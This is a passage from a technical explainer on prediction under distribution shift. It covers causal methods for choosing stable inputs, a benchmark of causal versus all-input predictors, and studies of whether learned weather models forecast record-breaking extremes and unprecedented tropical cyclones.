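It is hard to see which inputs are safe when there are more than a few variables. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced the selection diagram in 2011 to help with this. It is a causal graph that has an extra square node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. Anyone who leaves out an arrow from S to a variable is claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both domains.

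To find safe inputs, the analyst traces every path between S and the outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the chosen inputs block each one. Two rules determine whether a path is blocked.

- If a path passes through a variable along a chain (A → B → C) or from a common cause (A ← B → C), using B as an input blocks the path.
- If two arrows on the path meet at a variable (A → B ← C), the path is already blocked, and using B or anything that B affects as an input opens it.

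If the inputs block every path, the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs in both domains. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* to decide which predictors an analyst can fit on source data and use unchanged in the new domain.

The pump example shows why the rule for meeting arrows holds. A faint reading may mean little wear or a weak sensor. Once we have a reading, learning which plant it came from tells us which sensor took it, and that should change our estimate of the wear. So the forecast from a given reading has to differ between plants. For the graph load → wear → vibration, the rules give these results.

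| S has an arrow to | Example | Inputs that give a stable forecast of wear |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Hotter months | Load, with or without vibration |
| Vibration | A different sensor | Load |
| Load and vibration | Both of these | Load |
| Wear | A new make of bearing | None |

Even in the last row, the diagram implies that wear causes vibration in the same way at both plants. Engineers who learn how common worn bearings are at the new plant can therefore use Bayes' rule to combine that rate with the known relationship between wear and vibration, as in the correction for label shift. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability covers the more general question of which target quantities can be derived from source data, the diagram and whatever the analyst can measure in the target.

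*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* applies this notation to lung cancer. Smoking raises the risk of the disease, and the disease causes weight loss. If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors find some cancers before the patients have lost much weight, so the diagram needs an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. Any conclusion drawn from the diagram depends on the decision to draw no other arrow from the policy. Wider screening may also find slow-growing tumours that doctors would otherwise never have diagnosed. The policy would then affect the diagnosis directly, and no choice of inputs would be safe.

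Some effects of the outcome can be safe inputs, as well as its causes. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears. If the other symptom appears the same way in both populations, a predictor that uses it together with the causes will do better than one that uses the causes alone. When no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, one can find the best stable set of inputs by starting with all of them and removing each direct effect of the outcome whose mechanism changes, along with everything that effect influences.

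The recipe requires knowing which variables the arrows from S point to, which cannot be learned from source data. For example, a plant that has only used one type of sensor has no records of how another type would respond.

### Learning stable relationships from several source domains

Data from several source domains can supply part of the missing knowledge, because a relationship that varies among them is unlikely to hold in the next one. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used this idea in their 2016 method, invariant causal prediction. The method assumes that the mechanism of the outcome is the same in every domain. It tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the outcome's relationship to that subset is the same in all source domains, and returns the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

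Suppose the engineers have wear measurements from two plants. At the first, a is 1 and X1 averages 0. At the second, a is 0.5 and X1 averages 1. The four possible subsets give the following results.

- The empty set fails, because average wear is higher at the second plant.
- Vibration alone fails, because its best coefficient is 0.89 at the first plant and 1.33 at the second.
- Load and vibration together fail, because their best weights are 0.2 and 0.8 at the first plant but 0.5 and 1 at the second.
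- Load alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 at both.

The method correctly returns load. But if the two plants had run at the same loads, wear would have had the same distribution at both, so the empty set would also have passed. The empty set shares no inputs with any other set, so the method would have returned nothing. Kostin and colleagues note that an empty or very small answer is common in practice, either because the source domains are too alike or because an unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

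When invariant causal prediction finds only some of the causes, the result can be worse than finding none, because it looks usable. Kostin and her co-authors construct an example with two causes of the outcome, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, each effect is the outcome plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. The source domains differ only in the level of X1, so the method returns X1 and misses X2. In the target domain, X1, X2 and X3 all shift by t.

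| Inputs used | Expected squared error in the target |
|---|---|
| X1 only (the answer from invariant causal prediction) | 2 + t² |
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect, X4 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Testing every subset is also impractical for inputs such as pixels, which are numerous and have no causal meaning individually. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead looks for a transformation of the inputs after which a single rule is the best possible in every source domain. For the two plants above, one such transformation keeps load and discards vibration. In the four-input case, however, the ordinary predictor that uses all the inputs is already the best in both source domains. Invariant risk minimization therefore discards nothing, and its error grows without limit, as in the last row of the table. The method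 can remove only relationships that vary among the source domains, because the source data contain no evidence about a relationship that will vary for the first time in the target.

Later methods differ in which relationship they require to stay the same. Wang and Veitch (2022) show in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the right requirement depends on the causal structure of the problem. They discuss a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the pictures. The disease causes the damage visible in the photograph, so the stable relationship is the chance of that damage given the disease. For a panel of medical tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease, the stable relationship may instead be the chance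 of disease given its causes. A method that imposes this second kind of stability on the retinal problem can discard useful information or keep misleading information.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on collections of images and found that none systematically beat ordinary fitting on the pooled source data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theory behind the methods assumes either many diverse source domains or knowledge of the target domain. With only a few source domains, nobody can check whether the conditions for success hold, and a method that forces the domains to look alike may remove information the predictor needs.

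### A test on 16 prediction tasks

A simpler strategy is to choose the causes of the outcome by hand, using existing knowledge. A theorem shows that the predictor that uses the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed, the inputs include all of the outcome's direct causes, and the inputs may shift by any amount.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests whether this strategy helps on real data. Nastl and Hardt took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with records from more than one domain, and sorted the inputs using published research and medical advice. They classed an input as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. The arguably causal inputs included all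 of these, plus inputs with plausible but uncertain effects and inputs that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal inputs, which the outcome almost certainly affects.

In a task of diagnosing diabetes across racial groups, for example, researchers classed four of the 25 inputs as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and can gain weight on insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

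They then trained about 42,000 models, using many fitting methods on each set of inputs. In all 16 tasks, the models with every available input had the highest accuracy in both the source and target domains, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal inputs came second, and those with causal inputs came last. Causal inputs also didn't make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop between domains. Their drop was significantly larger than with all inputs in seven tasks. It was smaller in only one, predicting death in hospital, because the models gave nearly every patient the same forecast.

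The most surprising result was that adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the target in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant forecast in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

Automated methods did not improve the causal approach. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimization and related methods on the eight tasks with enough source domains, and none beat an ordinary model fitted to the arguably causal inputs. They also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified at least one cause in only one of them.

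Nastl and Hardt also checked whether the way they had sorted the inputs could explain the result, by adding or removing single inputs and by drawing 500 random subsets for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, produced subsets that clearly beat the full set. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception is not evidence for choosing causal inputs. They could not explain why these subsets did better.

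### Why all the inputs did better

One possible explanation is that the shifts were mild. The theorem about direct causes concerns the worst case, and an ordinary move between states or hospitals may be far from it. In the pump example, the full predictor does better over a sixfold range of a. In the four-input example, using all four inputs beats using only the two causes until t exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal inputs became the best choice only after a strong shift.

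Another explanation is that the records leave out important causes. Nastl and Hardt classed only 4 of 23 inputs as causes of income, and 5 of 7,491 as causes of death in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Such models have little accuracy to lose in a new domain, but they aren't very useful.

Missing causes do further damage when they change between domains, but effects of the outcome can then stand in for them. Suppose the lubricant at plant B is dirtier than at plant A, nobody records it, and it raises the average of U by 1. The predictor that uses only load now underestimates wear by 1 on average, and its error doubles from 1 to 2. The full predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, because the extra wear shows up in the vibration reading and the predictor accounts for 80% of it. This might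 be why anti-causal inputs helped in all five tasks, although Nastl and Hardt did not test that explanation directly.

The dirty lubricant violates the theorem's central assumption because U is part of the mechanism for wear. With people, changes in mechanism may be normal. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. A predictor that uses only causes has no protection against such changes.

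They also suggest a non-causal explanation. Under pure covariate shift between domains that contain the same inputs, the best rule in one domain is the best rule in all of them, so a predictor that fits well across all the inputs in the source is already close to the best rule for the target. This may be true of some of the tasks, but it can't be the general explanation for social data, given how often Liu and colleagues found conditional shift behind large falls in accuracy.

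People who favour causal methods can fairly reply that the study's sets of causal inputs were crude. The narrow set left out many real causes by design. The wider set was meant to include them, and in 15 of the 16 tasks its drop in accuracy between domains was statistically indistinguishable from the drop when using all inputs. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against keeping only the surest causes than against using causal knowledge more generally. Its data also come entirely from records about people and institutions. Restricting the inputs would sacrifice less where instruments can measure most of the direct causes, as in many machines.

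Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods may succeed elsewhere, such as in predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital or deaths in hospital after a change of computer system. In both cases, there is a specific reason to expect some inputs to change meaning. For records about people, a reasonable default is therefore to keep all the inputs and remove one only when there is such a reason.

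### Using a few target outcomes to choose

Kostin and colleagues respond to the disappointing benchmarks by relying less on causal knowledge. An analyst who is unsure of some arrows in the selection diagram can fit one predictor for each set of inputs that might be stable, plus one that uses all the inputs, and then choose among them using a small sample of outcomes from the target domain.

Their procedure splits that sample in half. It uses the first half to fit a new predictor on target data alone, and discards any source predictor whose forecasts differ too much from the new predictor's. It uses the second half to blend the remaining predictors, discards those whose forecasts differ too much from the blend's, and repeats until there are none left to discard. If the first stage discards every source predictor, the analyst uses the one fitted on target data. This guards against negative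 transfer, where source data lead to worse forecasts than the target sample alone would have given.

The number of target outcomes required depends on the margin, which is the gap in target error between the good candidates and the bad ones. When source data are plentiful and the best candidate is accurate, it is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) / margin

on top of a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. Take the two pump predictors at a new plant. If a = 0, their errors are 1.8 and 1, a margin of 0.8. If a = 0.4, the errors are 0.85 and 1, a margin of about 0.15, so telling them apart takes over five times as many inspected bearings.

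Kostin and her co-authors also prove that no other method could do fundamentally better. With two candidates and too few outcomes for the size of the margin, every method sometimes has an error well above the better candidate's. But when the margin is small, picking the wrong predictor adds little error.

In linear models, the margin between stable and unstable predictors grows with the square of the shift, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ a lot. Simulations of the four-input case agreed. The procedure relied on all the inputs when the shift was small and switched to the causes and the stable effect when the shift was large. Moderate shifts were the hardest. Four target outcomes were too few to rule out the bad candidates, but eight brought the error much closer to the stable predictor's.

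The researchers also tried the procedure on sensor readings from a laboratory light tunnel and on the activity of ten human genes. For the genes, there were so many unrecorded influences that invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs. They therefore started from all 512 subsets of the nine genes available as inputs, which amounts to using no causal knowledge. The theory covers only linear predictors. Within that limit, it fits Nastl and Hardt's results well, because it implies that a stable set of inputs helps little when the shift is mild.

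### When a mechanism transfers but no set of inputs does

Methods that look for stable inputs can also miss relationships that would transfer. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which all the variables are digits from 0 to 9. In the source, Y is X1 − X2 plus occasional noise, and in the target it is X3 − X2 plus the same noise, with results wrapping around at 10. No subset of the three inputs has the same relationship to Y in both domains, even though the mechanism in both is subtraction. An analyst who knows which variables are subtracted in each domain can learn the mechanism from source data, replace X1 with X3, and predict Y in the target without any outcome data from the target.

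The same approach extends to chains of mechanisms. A source domain that contains examples of taking a maximum, taking a minimum and subtracting has all the parts needed to compute a greatest common divisor, even if no variable in the source is one. An analyst who doesn't know how the parts fit together can search over combinations and use a small number of target outcomes to choose one. The number of outcomes required grows with the size of the smallest combination that works. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the stress in a new bridge from laws established on different structures.

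A mechanism can also stay the same while a hidden variable changes. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (2026), Jalaldoust and Bareinboim consider panels of people who answer moral questions. A forecast of the answer combines what sort of person is likely to respond to a given question with what that sort of person would say. If a new panel has a different mix of people, only the first changes. The source data show only the combination, so they narrow down the right forecast for the new panel but don't fully determine it. Their method searches through the target domains that remain possible and picks the predictor whose worst error across them is lowest.

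On a standard artificial test, where the colour of a handwritten digit goes with one label in the source and the opposite label in the target, this method reached 76% accuracy. Invariant risk minimization, ordinary fitting and several other methods scored about 10% because they relied on colour. The difference is large, but the test's designers deliberately built in the reversal. On more realistic image collections, the paper describes the method's results only as competitive.

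### Robustness to many shifts requires a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that may seem to conflict with Nastl and Hardt's results. The theorem concerns an agent that makes decisions under uncertainty and is told how its environment has shifted. The agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones in that environment. If its regret stays low across a large enough set of shifts, including interventions on each variable that matters, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of how the data arise. The approximation becomes exact as the regret approaches zero. The theorem applies to tasks where the decision doesn't alter the variables the agent is trying to predict.

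The pumps show roughly why this is true. If someone replaces the vibration readings with random numbers, the best weight on vibration falls to zero, because changing a reading doesn't change the wear. Setting the loads at random instead leaves the best weights at 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the weight on load would have fallen to zero if load were an effect of wear. So a system that gives the right weights after every such intervention contains the information about which variable causes which, and an observer could recover it by watching how the weights change.

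Nastl and Hardt studied a much less demanding problem, in which each predictor was tested on one naturally occurring move from source to target. A predictor can do well on one move without containing any causal information. The theorem also doesn't imply that predictors should use only causes as inputs. An agent with a perfect causal model of the pumps would still give vibration a weight of 0.8 wherever the sensor works as it did in the source, and would reduce that weight only after learning that the sensor had changed.

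An analyst planning a single move doesn't need the complete model either. To move the alarm to plant B, the engineers only need to know whether anything there changes how bearings wear, and whether the new sensor position changes the readings enough to matter. They could check the second point before the move by fitting a few of plant A's pumps with both sensor setups.

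## Check for conditions beyond the training range: weather forecasts

Even if a relationship is the same in every domain, a predictor may have learned it over only part of its range. Suppose the engineers are right that load wears out bearings in the same way at both plants. If plant A never ran its pumps above half load, its records still contain no information about wear at full load. The next step is therefore to check coverage, the extent to which the training data include conditions like those in the target domain.

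Weather forecasting is a good place to study coverage because, since 2025, several research groups have tested how learned forecasts perform when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data.

### How a learned weather model works

Physics-based models forecast the weather by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Learned models replace the equations with a neural network fitted to past weather. Most of them train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. ERA5 provides temperature, wind, pressure and other variables on a grid with 0.25° spacing, about 28 km at the equator.

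Each training example pairs a past state with the state 6 to 24 hours later. Training adjusts the network to make its output for the first state as close as possible to the second, often measured by average squared error. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. With a six-hour step, a five-day forecast needs 20 passes.

On many common measures, such models now outperform the best physics-based ones while using a small fraction of the computing power. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* how unexpected this was, since an earlier estimate held that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, and the usual training data cover about 40 years.

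### Why the atmosphere is a favourable case

The atmosphere has the same advantages as other physical systems, such as constant laws and dense measurement. One network also forecasts weather for the entire planet, so weather in one region can supply training examples for another.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose a further reason, based on the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances in the smallest motions grow very quickly and spread to larger ones. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on it can learn how they usually influence large-scale weather without reproducing their rapid growth of errors. Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known learned models, comes in versions with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran them, the 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. The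 1-hour version also needs 24 times as many passes to cover the same period, which gives errors more chances to build up. But training on more complete data also made large-scale forecasts worse in a simplified simulated system.

If this explanation is right, the network's rule summarizes how large-scale weather has behaved since 1979 and may not hold at higher intensities. The same study gives another reason to doubt that such networks have learned the underlying physics. A network trained on the same data in reverse order "forecast" past weather with skill for 6.5 days. Running the equations of physics backwards fails almost at once, because friction and similar processes destroy the information needed.

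### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and prepared five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Lower air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone indicates a stronger storm.

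| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number of states, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

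The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest of the five hurricane categories. The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each training set, from different random starting values. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

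Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the typical result. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full and random sets showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with its pressure still above 980 hPa after five days.

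The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, these networks predicted that it would strengthen for about a day, then almost stop strengthening as it approached 988 hPa. When the storm was already past that limit at the start, they predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The smaller training set doesn't explain these results, because networks trained on the random set, which was just as small, did about as well as those trained on the full one.

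A user would have had no warning of this failure. The forecasts looked plausible for a moderate Category 3 storm. On ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics, the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others. They also matched the others on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

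Checking each variable's range would not have revealed the gap either. Pressures below 988 hPa are common in storms outside the tropics, and Sun and colleagues had left those storms in the training data. The data also included tropical storms, but none with pressures that low. The examples from outside the tropics didn't help because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and the strongest winds blow near its centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and low pressure there often comes with only light wind.

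### Strong storms from another ocean

The networks did much better when only one ocean's strong cyclones were missing from the training data. They forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on everything. They did worse on the others, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the strong-cyclone data, and the North Atlantic for about 9%.

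This partial success is transfer between regions, which is easier than extrapolation because the training data includes the same intensity in another region. Extrapolation requires forecasting an intensity absent from all the training data. Even transfer between regions wasn't guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly contain the location and a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

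The experiment provides unusually clean evidence about extrapolation, but it covers only one model and one type of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. The team did not test this because each network took about a week to train on four processors.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models more broadly, on real records. They found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every ERA5 land grid cell outside Antarctica. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records,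 though a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

The study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all weather in 2020, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). The gap was widest for forecasts up to a few days ahead.

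The learned models forecast too little heat on record hot days and too little cold on record cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, while those of HRES grew much less. The learned models also forecast fewer records than occurred, and tended to miss the same ones as each other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They expected similar trouble from models that forecast probabilities, because those models learn from the same historical data.

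### How selecting extreme days biases the comparison

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, partly on statistical grounds: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimize squared error, so they estimate the average of all the ways the weather might develop. Even a perfect forecast of that average underestimates how extreme the weather is on days selected for being extreme.

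For example, suppose that the difference between a day's temperature and the normal temperature is the sum of a signal, which the forecaster can know in advance, and noise, which nobody can. The two are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero, and have the same variance. The perfect mean forecast is then the signal. Now select the days that turned out 4 °C above normal. On average, signal and noise each contributed half of those 4 degrees, so the perfect forecast for these days averages 2 °C. In general,

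average forecast on days with outcome y = y × variance of signal / (variance of signal + variance of noise)

With equal variances this is y/2. The forecast is 3 °C too low on days 6 °C above normal, and 4 °C too low on days 8 °C above. The shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the day was, although nothing caps the forecast. The forecast is still unbiased, because days for which it predicts 4 °C above normal turn out 4 °C above normal on average.

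Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't assume bell curves. If some outcomes pass a threshold and others don't, a perfect mean forecast will be too low on average for the ones that pass, and raising the threshold can't shrink that shortfall. So errors that grow as outcomes exceed the record by more are not, by themselves, evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared an operational version of GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting cases by forecast avoids the bias, and HRES still did better.

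The bias doesn't explain everything, because HRES was tested on the same selected days and fell short by less. Wessel and colleagues argue that a single physics-based run isn't comparable with a forecast of the average, because it isn't smoothed, but the lack of smoothing alone wouldn't reduce the shortfall. If a physics-based model got the signal right and added random noise unrelated to the real noise, its forecasts would also average 2 °C above normal on days that turned out 4 °C above normal. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. Unrelated noise would put it above the average only about half the time, so the two must have differed in some other way. HRES may have benefited from its finer grid, for instance, or the ensemble average may have been too cool.

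### Probability forecasts of the 2022 records

A forecast of only the average can't show that a record is possible but unlikely. If the signal is 2 °C above normal and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a good forecast should report about a 16% chance of a temperature more than 4 °C above normal. Weather services estimate this chance with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in random choices during the run. If 8 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability is 16%.

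Both October studies tested learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), on heat over land up to five days ahead. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score includes days without a record, so a model can't improve it by forecasting records too often. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

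The physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of its members, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced its range to 9% to 16%, which suggests that its members were often too cool or too similar. However, this measure includes only records that occurred, so it doesn't count false alarms, and the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Its Brier score, which accounts for both kinds of error, improved by only 14%.

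Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated four learned ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead. They sorted the records by depth, which is the margin over the old record divided by the usual year-to-year variation of that month's extreme. Their score penalizes errors in the forecast probabilities of all values beyond a given threshold, on every day, whether or not the weather reaches that threshold. The table gives the range of the learned ensembles' improvement over the physics-based ensemble for heat.

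| Lead time | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |

The learned ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat grew with depth, the opposite of what we would expect if their forecasts were capped. They mostly kept their lead for cold, but it shrank for wind. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead for wind at every depth and lead time, but WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble when forecasting the deepest wind records ten days ahead. GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, was worse for wind throughout.

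The large improvement on deep heat records is weak evidence that WeatherNext 2 is better at forecasting the extremes that occur. Only 28 cases in the whole year, counting each grid cell and time separately, were two standard deviations beyond the old record, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwaves. Most of the improvement came from days without such a record, because the physics-based ensemble had forecast these extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but on the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's error two days ahead was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The cold records offer better evidence for WeatherNext 2, whose average penalty on the 203 equally deep cold cases was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

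### Choosing the reference data

All these comparisons depend on which estimate of the weather is treated as the truth. ERA5 is one estimate, and another is ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions that HRES starts from. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring each model against its own kind of data, with ERA5 for the learned models and the operational analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. This table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for two-day forecasts of the same heat records.

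| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Fuxi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES is the worst of the four in one column and the best in the other. Following common practice and comparing its 0.87 °C with GraphCast's 1.42 °C makes HRES look clearly better, but part of that difference comes from the reference data. The ranking also flips for ordinary days, so we can learn little about extremes in particular from the flip. For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records against both references. This part of Zhang and colleagues' result is more robust, though it still rests on cases selected by outcome.

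The replies are open to the same criticism. Wessel and colleagues' main results use the operational analysis as the reference, and developers had fine-tuned both learned models on it. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records. Wessel and colleagues then tested the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. In that test, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This is the most convincing support for the learned ensembles because none of the models trained directly on station data, although the operational analysis and ERA5 both use it.

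The models' training periods also differ. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, whereas GenCast-mini's training data stopped in 2018. Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979 to 2017, so some of their records may have fallen within the range of WeatherNext 2's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021, but how far a record lies from the training data still varies from model to model.

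Both replies also cover only one year. They are good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast local heat records at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a weakness in extrapolation.

### Forecasts of tropical cyclones

In a third study from October 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. They scored each ensemble on how much probability it placed near the cyclone's observed positions. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts. The operational GenCast did better on 78%.

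Both models still forecast peak winds that were too weak, particularly in the first days. This fits Sun and colleagues' results, in which even networks trained without any strong cyclones could forecast the paths of strong ones. The study was not designed to test extrapolation, since it included every cyclone of Category 1 or above and the models had trained on many strong storms.

The weak winds may come partly from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, and the distribution of wind speeds in both models' forecasts stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. Sun and colleagues note that more Category 5 cyclones occurred between 2018 and 2023 than the 20 that reached their threshold in ERA5. A training set can therefore lack examples of an intensity that has occurred many times, because the data underestimate it.

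The forecasts did preserve the link between wind and pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two across forecasts of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. A model can get the relationship between variables nearly right while underestimating how extreme they become.

### Local records and unseen intensities

The two sides of the dispute partly studied different things. Most of the records that Zhang, Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues examined were local, meaning the most extreme value for one place in one calendar month. Such a value may be ordinary elsewhere or in another month. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but temperatures like that are common in Baghdad in July. A January record in London can be an unremarkable temperature there in April. Because one network learns from the whole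 globe, its training data may contain many similar conditions even when the past data for that place and month don't.

Forecasting such a record is more like the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed one ocean's strong storms from the training data than the one in which they removed all strong storms. Learned ensembles can therefore do well on heat records even though FourCastNet failed on cyclones stronger than any tropical storm in its training data. Similarly, the 2024 rain in Dubai was unprecedented there, but GraphCast forecast it well, possibly because comparable storms had occurred in other regions.

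A higher value elsewhere in the training data doesn't guarantee that the data covers a new extreme. Heatwaves in England and Iraq differ in humidity, soil and wind, and training on low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help with forecasting tropical cyclones. New conditions have to be compared with training examples of weather that works in a similar way. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that an atmospheric state can be unfamiliar even if it breaks no records.

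None of the October studies retrained a model without its strongest events, so it is still unknown whether learned ensembles can extrapolate to intensities absent from their training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments. The only direct test so far, on FourCastNet, was negative.

### Testing and extending the range

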